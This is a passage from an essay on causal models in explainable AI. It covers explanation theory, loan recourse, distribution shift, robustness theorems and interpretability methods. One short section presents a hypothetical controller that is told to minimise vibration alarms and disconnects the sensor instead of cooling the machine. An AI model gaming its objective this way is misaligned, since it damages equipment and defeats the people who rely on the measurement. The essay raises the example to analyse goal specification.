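Halpern regards this as a strength, since the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. In the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl had already accepted that causal claims are true only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different results for whether C caused E. The extra variables record a real difference if the fraud team investigates applications with two problems more thoroughly than others, but they are hard to justify if the team treats all referrals alike.

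Some researchers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a measure called causal responsibility. If n other things would have to change before a given cause made a difference, its responsibility is usually 1 / (1 + n). A mismatch that was the only cause of the referral has a responsibility of 1, but if the postcode would also have been enough by itself, each has 1/2. This helps to rank causes of unequal strength. But if an applicant has ten problems and any one of them would have been enough, each scores 1/10, and the bank still has to decide which to mention.

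### What the listener already knows

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) treat an explanation as a cause that the listener did not already know about. They borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. A listener who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while one who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes the disease.

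Their basic definition represents the listener's knowledge as the set of contexts that she considers possible. A fact explains an event to her if:

1. The event happens in all of these contexts, because she already accepts that it happened.
2. Wherever the fact holds in these contexts, it meets the first two conditions for being a cause of the event.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do.
4. She considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

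Suppose the applicant knows the bank's rule and that her postcode is on the list, but has not noticed the mismatch. The mismatch, not the postcode, then explains the referral to her. A fraud officer who knows the rule and has seen both facts can't get an explanation, because he has nothing left to learn. A colleague who has seen the facts but does not know the rule needs part of the causal model, such as "the program refers everyone with a listed postcode". Halpern and Pearl's general definition allows for this by letting an explanation combine facts with causal information.

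An AI that uses this definition must therefore estimate what each listener knows and decide how complete the explanation should be. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Victoria has a suntan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. She might have had bad weather there and gone to a tanning salon, so the holiday is only a partial explanation. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given her tan and her trip, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9. Adding "and it was sunny" raises its goodness to 1, but the longer statement is less likely to be true.

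Explanatory power is a separate measure of how likely the fact was to help cause the event, judged without knowing that the event happened. Oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire, but it has almost no explanatory power, because oxygen is always present and forests rarely burn. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that explanations with more power are typically less probable, but they offer no rule for weighing power against probability.

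Halpern and Pearl also note that people can create an explanation by naming something. Their example is a television that sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons. A missing picture may have no complete explanation if those reasons are left outside the model, but it has one once the modeller turns them into a named variable. Halpern and Pearl suggest that people have introduced gods in this way, and that doctors do something similar when naming a cluster of symptoms. A bank that tells an applicant her "risk indicator" was high may also have given her only a name for unknown causes.

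### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) turns this into a calculation on a causal model. The calculation finds the causes of P and what would have caused Q, then discards whatever the two have in common.

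His example is a program that identifies small animals in pictures by features such as legs, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it classified a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the answer is that the animal has four wings instead of two, and has a stinger. Its six legs are also a cause of the classification, but they aren't part of this answer because flies have six legs too. They become part of the answer if the question is why the program didn't classify the picture as a spider.

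Some philosophers have objected that contrastive explanation is not a distinct kind of explanation, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that explaining P and the absence of Q would take a full account of both, whereas explaining the contrast takes much less. For example, someone who knows only how many wings an insect has can explain why it is a bee rather than a fly.

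Miller separates questions about an imagined alternative from questions about two real cases. Suppose the fraud team clears our applicant and a second program decides on the loan. It approves the loan if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 100

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. She has an income of 60 and savings of 15, which gives a score of 90, so the bank refuses. She might compare herself with several people:

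- Her neighbour has the same income and savings of 22, scores 104 and gets a loan. The difference is savings.
- Her brother has the same savings and an income of 80, scores 110 and gets a loan. The difference is income.
- She herself got a loan last year with the same figures, when the threshold was 85. The difference is the bank's rule.

Each answer correctly explains the same refusal. Miller's method covers all three comparisons, including the one between two versions of a program, but it does not determine which comparison she has in mind, and people often don't state theirs. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anyone.

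Action influence models, which explain the moves of game-playing agents, also compare a chosen action with one a person expected. Miller's definition works with any definition of actual cause in causal models, so its results can differ depending on which one is used.

### Advice on how to change the decision

The applicant may care more about how to get the loan than why the bank refused it. Researchers call a way to reverse an automated decision "algorithmic recourse". One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of 70, since 70 + 2 × 15 = 100. This is true of the program, but using it as advice assumes that her savings would stay at 15 while her income rose.

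Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should instead describe interventions in a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Suppose people save a quarter of their income, plus or minus an amount particular to each person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to her: 15 − 60/4 = 0.
2. Raise her income by an amount d, whatever normally determines it.
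3. Recompute the rest. Her savings become 15 + d/4 and her score becomes 60 + d + 2 × (15 + d/4), or 90 + 1.5d.

She needs 10 more points, so d is about 6.7. At an income of 66.7, her savings are 16.7 and her score is 100. An adviser who treats income and savings as independent would tell her to get a raise 50% larger than she needs. To recommend the right raise, the adviser must know how her savings respond to income, which is a fact about her household and not part of the lending rule.

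Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German credit data set. For one 32-year-old man whom the predictor classed as a risk, the usual method recommended being 38, which would mean waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, the usual advice required an average of 39% more effort with one type of predictor and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort, and on equations that they fitted to the data after assuming which variables caused which.

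The simpler advice overstates the change the applicant needs to make, but following it would still get her the loan. It can also understate the change needed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need another 0.5 of income if his spending stayed the same. But if he spends half of anything extra he earns, he needs another 1, and if he spends all of it, no raise will be enough. In either case, he would be refused again after following the simpler advice.

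Karimi and colleagues prove that the simple kind of advice works in general only if nothing else depends on the features the person changes. Their own method guarantees success if the causal model, including its equations, is true, but they admit that people rarely know the true model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model, although a method that needs only the causal graph can find advice that is highly likely to work. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes the model is available and leaves learning the graph to future work.

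Even advice from a true model can fail, because a person's circumstances change between applications. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to retaking an exam. A student who failed may follow the advice to attend office hours, but her sleep and stress will also have changed by the retake. If our applicant raises her income to 66.7 and then spends 1 on car repairs, her savings are 15.7, her score is 98 and the bank refuses her again. The bank might also raise its threshold in the meantime.

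Someone must also decide what recourse is meant to achieve. The applicant could borrow 5 from a relative, bring her savings to 20 and reach a score of 100, but she would be no better able to repay the loan. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes causal recourse, which seeks actions that change the program's decision, from a version that seeks to improve the outcome the program predicts. A bank would presumably prefer the second kind, though the applicant might not.

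### Choosing among correct explanations

One causal model can therefore support many correct explanations of a decision. To draw an explanation from the model, someone first has to choose a definition of cause, a contrast and a level of detail.

The level of detail is especially hard to choose for images. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a research hub on healthcare AI, describes a tool called ReX that finds parts of an image that are sufficient to cause a program's classification. On one brain scan, the program correctly detected cancer, but ReX showed that it had relied on the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour. A list of several thousand pixels would have been just as correct, but few doctors would have learned anything from it. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, accepts that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone.

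A program can make some of these choices. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) presents CEMA, which explains the behaviour of self-driving cars. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA simulates many ways the traffic could have developed from an earlier moment. It then ranks the features of the traffic by how closely each is associated with the lane change. The method follows a psychological theory of how people select causes, and 200 participants rated its explanations at least as highly as ones that other people had written. This is a sensible way to choose an explanation that sounds natural, but an accident investigator may need the cause that people tend to overlook.

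Whoever chooses the explanation can also mislead without saying anything false. The bank could tell our first applicant that the program referred her because of the income mismatch, and never mention the postcode. The mismatch is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. A correct causal model guarantees that each precise question has a definite answer, which someone with access to the model can check, but not that a person receives the explanation she needs.

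A defender of causal models can reply that nobody needs a single best explanation if the model can answer any follow-up question. The applicant can ask whether the program would have referred her without the mismatch (yes), with an unlisted postcode (yes), and with neither problem (no). She then knows how the rule applied to her, and the bank's definition of "cause" hardly matters. She can also ask about the program's internal steps to find out whether it checked her postcode at all.

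Karimi offers a formal version of this reply. He sorts the questions people ask about AI into six kinds, covering the data, how the program works and its individual decisions, and proves that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary to answer them all. The sufficiency result supports the reply, since a full model determines what would happen under any change to its variables. The necessity result is less impressive, because Karimi defines a complete answer as one that matches the true model and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six kinds of question. He defends the theorems as an ideal against which to measure real methods, and concedes that such complete knowledge is "rarely accessible".

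Some follow-up questions also don't fit the model's variables. Karimi mentions "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", which is natural to ask after an accident but hard to express as an intervention. Even when every question has an answer, somebody has to decide which to ask, and a program with 20 yes-or-no inputs allows more than a million combinations of changes. An applicant who has heard only about her income has no reason to ask about her postcode, but an auditor who has seen other banks use lists of postcodes would probably start there.

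## Does a causal model make an AI's decisions more reliable?

Advocates of causal models expect them to improve an AI's decisions as well as its explanations, especially when the AI works in conditions unlike those it learned from. These are separate benefits, because an auditor can know exactly how a program reaches its decisions and still find them bad. If the advocates are right, a causal model makes an AI more trustworthy, whether or not its users trust it more.

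### Changes that break correlations

Suppose a hospital program estimates each patient's risk of a bloodstream infection from two entries in the patient's file. The first is whether the patient has a catheter, which can let bacteria into the blood. The second is whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors in this hospital use when they suspect an infection. They order it for 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. One patient in ten is infected, so half the patients with an order are infected, which makes the order a much better clue than the catheter.

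The program then moves to a second hospital, which tests every patient on admission.

| Entry in the file | Infected, first hospital | Infected, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Test ordered | 50% | 10% |
| No test ordered | 1% | no such patients |
| Catheter | 20% | 20% |
| No catheter | 5% | 5% |

If the program relies on test orders, it will now estimate everyone's risk at 50%, five times the true average. The catheter figures still hold, because the new policy changes who gets tested but doesn't affect how bacteria enter the blood.

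Researchers call a change like this a distribution shift. The argument for causal models is that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so a shift that alters one mechanism can leave the others unchanged. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives the usual formal version. If a shift does not change the equation that determines an outcome, the outcome's probability given all its direct causes stays the same. If the program can also observe all those causes, and nothing hidden affects both them and the outcome, a predictor that uses only the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over all such shifts.

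This guarantee no longer holds if the mechanism changes, for instance because the second hospital uses catheters with an antibacterial coating. And if the second hospital had ordered tests in the same way as the first, a program that ignored the orders would have been less accurate, because the orders were its best clue.

### Forecasts in new populations

In the largest test in this literature, causal predictors showed no advantage under real shifts. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one population. For every task, they picked out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a broader set that arguably do. They trained standard machine learning programs on each set and on all the features together. In all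 16 tasks, the programs that used all the features were more accurate, both in the population they were trained on and in the new one. The causal predictors also did not lose less accuracy when applied to the new population.

For example, the strict causal set for predicting diabetes contained sex, education, marital status and past smoking. A program with all the features could also use high blood pressure, which diabetes tends to cause. An effect of a disease can predict it better than any of its causes, and in these data the link mostly held after the move. The strict selection also removed almost all the features in some tasks. For predicting deaths in hospital, it kept 5 of 7,491. But the broader set kept 1,445 and still did worse than using all of them.

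Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three data sets with the widest gaps and found that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable, while many non-causal features barely changed. In the income data, Nastl and Hardt had classed place of birth and race as causes, but their relation to income varied a lot between populations. A true causal mechanism should be stable, so either the labels were wrong or hidden factors were involved. In an artificial data set where the non-causal relations reversed between training and testing, the causal predictor performed better.

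The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that tables of personal data meet its assumptions, and Machlanski and colleagues have in effect shown which assumptions failed. But a hospital choosing a program cannot know in advance whether its own data will meet those assumptions. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, which seems fair for forecasts from such data.

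Zuo and Wang explain how a non-causal feature can help or hurt. In their example, an outcome is the sum of a visible cause, a hidden cause and some noise. A third variable, the proxy, equals the hidden cause minus the visible one, plus noise of its own. All the causes and noises have a variance of 1. For predictors fitted to undisturbed data, the average squared errors work out as follows:

| Change of setting | Visible cause only | Visible cause and proxy |
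|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause rises by 2 on average | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in the proxy (standard deviation 2) | 2 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause moves, the proxy moves with it and protects the forecast. It does damage only when something corrupts the proxy itself.

Zuo and Wang therefore train a program to inspect the new setting before any outcomes are known and decide whether the proxies still look sound. In the infection example, the share of patients with a test order jumps from 18% to 100%, a large enough change to serve as a warning. Their method did better than fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though its gains on census incomes were small. It cannot work when harmless and harmful shifts look the same in the data.

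Some newer results are more favourable to causal structure in some conditions. *CAFE* (2026) uses a rough causal graph to build a predictor's inputs. Its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods under artificial shifts designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact. It kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when the state and year changed in real US census data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models of simulated groups of agents with and without the correct causal graph. The graph made no difference when the model could observe everything, but it helped when the model could observe only part of the environment or when the environment's layout changed.

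These tests all concern forecasts. An AI that chooses actions needs causal knowledge even if its environment stays the same, because its advice can change the conditions that produced the records, as in the drug example.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This applies however people built or trained the agent. The proof assumes the agent's performance and derives what it must have learned, rather than giving an AI a causal model and measuring its performance.

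"Nearly as well as possible" means with low regret. An agent's regret is the difference between its expected score and that of the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. The shifts are "local" interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it at a value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes for no. They also include random choices between such interventions. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every one of these shifts, then in almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. If δ = 0, they determine both exactly. For small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows.

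The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. A forecaster fits this description but a robot does not.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn.
- The agent receives a description of each shift.
- It copes with every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
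- Whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the list of variables and how the agent's score depends on them.

"Almost all" excludes environments with finely tuned probabilities, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the scores but not their average.

A small example shows how the proof works. A factory machine runs hot half the time and vibrates half the time, and 80% of the time it does both or neither. If heat causes the vibration, heating the machine makes it vibrate with a probability of 0.8. If the vibration causes the heat through friction, heating the machine from outside leaves that probability at 0.5. An agent bets on whether the machine is vibrating, without seeing it, and scores 1 point for a correct bet.

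A researcher who wants to know which of these the agent has learned can offer it a lottery. With probability q somebody heats the machine, and otherwise somebody clamps it still. Suppose heat does cause vibration. The expected scores are then:

- betting on "vibrating": 0.8q
- betting on "still": 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

These scores are equal when q = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. A perfect agent bets on "still" below that value and on "vibrating" above it. If vibration causes heat instead, the scores are 0.5q and 1 − 0.5q, which are equal only at q = 1, so "still" is the best bet for every q below 1. The researcher can vary q, find the value at which the agent switches bets, and calculate the probability of vibration under do(hot) as 1 / (2q), without asking the agent about causes.

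The full proof repeats this for each variable that directly affects the score, then for their causes, and so on backwards. It also shows why small regret leads to small errors. For example, an agent that may lose up to 0.05 points could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which would put the researcher's estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model of the environment that includes all common causes is enough to calculate the best policy under any shift of this kind. A slightly inaccurate model leads to only slight regret. Causal knowledge is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this demanding kind of robustness. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures certain diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what now works, so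 she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another, as would a medical AI that could match her.

No existing AI handles every possible intervention on everything in its environment, and one that performs well under only a few kinds of shift may have learned only a few causal facts. Training on a wide range of data doesn't guarantee that an AI will learn the causal structure. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data cannot determine that structure, no agent can learn it from them, and none will be robust to all those interventions.

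### Later versions of the theorem

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the first assumption, which extends the result to agents that act on their surroundings, such as industrial robots.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes of environment with changes of goal. Their agent works in one fixed environment that it can fully observe, and has to achieve many goals made up of n successive sub-goals. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine the probability P of each next state after each action, with an error of at most

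√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that reaches 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 with 11 sub-goals and at most 0.075 with 101. An agent that looks only one step ahead may not have learned these probabilities at all.

Such an agent has a model of what its actions do, but it may not know how the parts of its environment affect one another. It could know how often the machine will be hot and vibrating after each action it can take, but not whether heat causes vibration or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An AI may therefore complete a wide range of tasks in one factory without the causal knowledge it would need in another.

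*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the demands further, requiring low regret only on average over a set of test goals and letting the agent act partly at random. The effects of actions can still be recovered if the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but counterfactuals generally cannot, even if the agent is perfect on every test. So acting competently does not show that an AI could work out whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug.

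### A causal model that nobody can read

A robust AI may not be interpretable. Richens and Everitt encourage the opposite conclusion when they write that, if a controller is capable and robust enough, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of the system it controls.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the term "world model" misleading because it implies a claim about structure, that a mind contains a distinct part which represents the world and which it consults. The theorem is only about behaviour. Anyone who can query the agent about enough shifts can write down a causal model that matches its answers, but the agent may contain nothing that resembles that model. Richens and colleagues accept this about their own version of the theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses it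 to plan.

Extracting a causal model is also much harder than reading one. In the machine example, finding one number took a series of lotteries. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a researcher who followed the proof literally might have to find over ten million switching points, because each variable may respond differently to every combination of the other 19. She would also have to choose the variables herself, and the resulting model would describe the factory, not how the AI makes decisions.

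An AI's good behaviour in familiar conditions is limited evidence of how it will behave in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides an agent and derives bounds on how well anyone can predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. The theorems connect causal knowledge with robustness, but they don't show that it makes an AI more interpretable. A large neural network could be robust because it has learned the right causes and still be as hard to interpret as any other.

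### Where the graph comes from

Anyone building a readable causal model must decide which way the arrows point, and as in the drug example, records alone may not settle this. In the factory's records, the machine is both hot and vibrating 40% of the time, neither 40% of the time, only hot 10% and only vibrating 10%. A model in which heat causes vibration and one in which vibration causes heat both fit these figures perfectly. But a cooling system would cut vibration from 50% of the time to 20% if heat is the cause, and would not reduce it at all if heat is the effect.

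A third possibility is that worn parts cause both. Ganguly and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, which probably both depend on its wealth. Hidden causes can also operate alongside a direct effect, and then the records leave a wide range of answers open. Consider what would happen if somebody heated the machine every time:

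- In 40% of cases it was hot and vibrating anyway, so it would still vibrate.
- In 10% it was hot and still, so it would stay still.
- In the other 50% it was cool, and nobody has seen what it would have done if hot.

The probability of vibration under do(hot) could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. By the same reasoning, constant cooling could lower the probability of vibration to 0.1 or raise it to 0.6.

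An experiment can determine whether heat causes the vibration. Engineers could choose 100 such machines at random and heat them. About 80 would vibrate if heat is the sole reason for the correlation, and about 50 if it has no effect. Choosing at random also breaks any link between heating and wear. But many experiments are expensive, slow or unethical, and each one tests only the intervention that the experimenters made.

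Experts can often draw a causal graph's arrows from what they already know, though the dispute over the 16 prediction tasks shows how easily informed people mislabel causes. Sometimes no single label is right because a variable is both a cause and an effect. Nastl and Hardt note that obesity makes diabetes more likely and that insulin treatment can then increase a patient's weight. A causal graph without loops can represent this only if the modeller splits weight into separate variables for different times.

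Discovery algorithms try to find the arrows automatically. The classic PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either on their own or with some others held fixed, and then directs the remaining links where their pattern allows. It can't direct a link between two variables on their own, but a third variable can help. Suppose the factory also records whether the machine's shaft is misaligned, and finds that this is unrelated to heat in general. Among vibrating machines, however, the cool ones are more often misaligned. We should expect this if heat and misalignment both cause vibration, because a vibrating machine that isn't hot must have some other reason to vibrate. This pattern could not occur if misalignment caused vibration and vibration caused heat, since misaligned machines would then be hotter in general.

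Other third variables don't help us tell which way the causes run. If the factory records noise instead, heat may cause vibration, which then causes noise, or the chain may run the other way, or vibration may cause both. In all three cases, heat and noise are related but become independent once we hold vibration fixed. The basic algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and its tests make mistakes. Twenty unrelated variables form 190 pairs, so a first round of tests with the usual 5% error rate would wrongly keep about nine or ten links.

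Data from several settings can help an algorithm identify which variable is the cause. Suppose the factory moves to a warmer region, where the machine is hot 90% of the time, and that heat causes the vibration. As before, 80% of hot machines and 20% of cool ones vibrate. But the share of vibrating machines that are hot rises from 80% to 97%, and the share of non-vibrating machines that are hot rises from 20% to 69%. The direction that stays constant is probably the causal one, provided that the move affected only the heat. For the same reason, a model with the right causal direction needs to relearn one number after the move, while a model with the wrong direction needs to relearn three. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the correct model adapts faster by a large factor when a shift affects the cause.

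Causal discovery algorithms have had disappointing results on real data. When Nastl and Hardt tried the PC algorithm and ICP, which looks for relations that stay constant across settings, the algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than the researchers' own broader selection. Cox concedes that current methods do not fully automate valid causal discovery with high reliability. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* calls it "practically intractable" to learn robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors when few interventions are allowed.

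Language models absorb causal knowledge from text and are a newer source of arrows for a causal graph. They may settle a direction that the records leave open. Richens and Everitt observe that these models have the best accuracy on some tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers dispute whether they achieve it by reasoning causally. The dispute matters for drawing graphs because a model that repeats well-known relations will do well on a test of those relations, but friction heats some machines and heat warps others, and no text records which is happening in the machine being modelled. A suggested arrow is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

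All these methods also need someone to choose the variables. If "hot" covers both a hot bearing and a hot casing, and only the bearing matters, the effect of making the machine hot depends on which part the engineer heats, so no single arrow or number can be right. *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets*, by Rawal, Raglin and colleagues, shows how badly this can go wrong. They described the animals in 1,000 pictures of tigers and zebras by 17 attributes and ran the PC algorithm. In the resulting graph, 11 attributes, including diet, habitat and strength, had a direct causal effect on the animal's classification. But a network that classifies photographs has no access to an animal's diet, and diet does not cause an animal to be a tiger or a zebra. Rawal and colleagues had no true graph to check theirs against, yet they write that adding causal learning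 gives a model "where trustworthiness is achieved".

### A correct model with a bad goal

Suppose the factory gives a controller a correct causal model of the machine and instructs it to minimise vibration alarms. Cooling the machine would reduce the alarms from 50% of the time to 20%, but disconnecting the sensor would eliminate them. The controller will therefore disconnect the sensor, and the vibration will continue to damage the machine. A controller whose model left out the sensor's wiring would cool the machine instead.

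Richens and Everitt prove that one causal model is enough to calculate the best policy for any score that depends on its variables, but the model does not determine which score the AI pursues. An engineer and a saboteur can both use the knowledge that heat causes vibration. Better causal knowledge makes an AI more effective at pursuing its goal, which makes the AI more reliable if it is well directed and more dangerous if it isn't.

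Defenders of causal models can reply that people can at least see and correct an explicit model's assumptions. An engineer who sees in a diagram that the score depends on the alarm can make the score depend on the vibration instead. If she doubts the arrow from heat to vibration, she can heat a machine and see whether its vibration changes. Causal models may also help people write better goals, since Richens and Everitt list formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation that all require a causal model.

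The engineer has to notice the fault first, though, which is easier in a diagram with three variables than in one with three thousand. Correcting the diagram changes the AI's behaviour only if the AI uses it to make decisions.

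## Does the explanation describe what the AI really computed?

A causal diagram shown beside an AI's decision can come from three places. The AI may have used it to calculate the decision. An analyst may have fitted it afterwards to a list of the AI's past decisions, which makes it a surrogate. Or the AI may be a language model that wrote the diagram, or an equivalent paragraph, when somebody asked for its reasons. Users can't tell these apart on screen, and a faithful explanation requires something different in each case.

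### When the AI runs the model it shows

The advertising adviser chooses the split that gives the largest value of 4√T + 3√W. Showing users this formula explains the choice faithfully if the program really maximises it, with those figures, and nothing changes the result afterwards.

The company can check by intervening on the equation, for example by changing the 4 to a 1. If the recommendation moves from 16 and 9 to 2.5 and 22.5, the program is using the equation. If it stays at 16 and 9, the program isn't using it. If it moves to 10 and 15, somebody has probably added a rule that television must get at least 10 thousand dollars. Comparing the original recommendation with the equation would not have revealed this rule, because the rule had no effect on that recommendation.

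With a surrogate, the check has to start from the other end, by changing the AI's input and seeing whether the surrogate still matches.

### A surrogate that matches 95% of the records

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients has enough of the drug for half of them, and a neural network decides who gets it. An analyst fits a simple model to the network's past recommendations and finds a short rule that gives the drug to severe patients but not to mild ones. The rule matches the network in 95% of the records. It is also medically sound, since the severe patients gain most from the drug.

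The network relies on the ward code. It recommends the drug for everyone in the acute ward and nobody in the general ward.

| | Acute ward (drug) | General ward (no drug) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 475 | 25 |
| Mild | 25 | 475 |

The analyst's surrogate could not use the ward code because she had left it out as an administrative detail. To test the surrogate, she can switch every patient's ward code in a copy of the records and leave severity unchanged. All 1,000 recommendations flip, and the surrogate now matches only 5% of them. The recommendations would not have changed if severity drove them. If she changes only severity, they stay the same.

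The 50 mismatches in the original records, which looked like noise, were the patients for whom the network made the wrong decision. A doctor who asks why a severe patient in the general ward got no drug will learn from the surrogate that severe patients get it, and may conclude that the network's decision was based on evidence that her patient's case is mild. If the hospital later moves its severe patients to another ward, the network will deny all of them the drug, but the explanation will still reassure doctors that severe patients get it.

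Part of the problem is that ward and severity nearly always go together in the records. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, generates its own data. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model to the results around that case. If the analyst had varied ward and severity independently, the severity rule would have matched only half the recommendations, but she would have needed to think of varying the ward. CHAI warns against causal interpretations of LIME and of SHAP, which scores each input's contribution to a result.

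An explanation is also not better merely because it describes causes in the world. When Rawal and colleagues applied LIME to their classifier of tigers and zebras, it highlighted the head, pattern, colour and fur. They consider LIME limited because it could not highlight diet or strength, but the classifier's only input was pixels, so an explanation that mentioned either would have been unfaithful to it.

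Editing the records shows that the advice depends on the ward code, but it doesn't show how the network uses the code. One network might pass the code straight to the recommendation, while another might combine it with blood tests into an internal estimate of how ill the patient is. The explanation "severity drives the advice" would be false for the first network and partly true for the second, because the second bases its advice on an estimate of severity. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell which kind it is.

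### Swapping activity inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations. They can also intervene by overwriting some of them and letting the later layers run as usual.

Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test whether a simple causal model describes a network. The central requirement in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) is that the two have "the same counterfactual behavior". If researchers change a variable in the simple model and make the matching change to the network activations that supposedly carry it, the model and the network should produce the same output.

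Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows how this works. A network receives two pairs of items and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One hypothesis is that it first checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers can test this with a swap:

1. Run the network on A A, B B. Both pairs match, so it answers yes.
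2. Run it on C D, E F. Neither pair matches, so it answers yes again.
3. Run it on A A, B B once more, but overwrite the activations for "the first pair matches" with their values from the second run.

In the simple model, the first pair now counts as a mismatch and the second still counts as a match, so the output should be no. If the network also outputs no, that is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because it output yes for both original inputs. Real networks rarely match a simple model on every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers therefore measure the fit as the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in both.

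In the hospital, an analyst could copy the supposed severity estimate from a severe patient's run into a mild patient's run. If the network uses such an estimate, the mild patient should now get the drug.

### When the mapping does the work

A variable such as "the first pair matches" may not sit in any single neuron, so researchers train a mapping that recombines a layer's activations into new quantities that fit the algorithm well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network fits any algorithm that gives the same answers on the task, so a good fit doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Their main assumptions are that every layer retains all the information in the input, that for any given output, each layer has activations that produce it, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

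Roughly, if a layer's activations still determine the whole input, the mapping can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. The mapping has then carried out the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from the fit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for this task fitted the models perfectly, even untrained models with random weights.

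The obvious response is to restrict the mapping. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, which add up weighted activations, the fit for the largest model came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, roughly in line with its ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the choice of mappings depends on what we want from an explanation. A common reason to favour linear mappings is that later parts of a system can easily use information stored linearly. But the same paper mentions small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and a linear test might miss what they compute.

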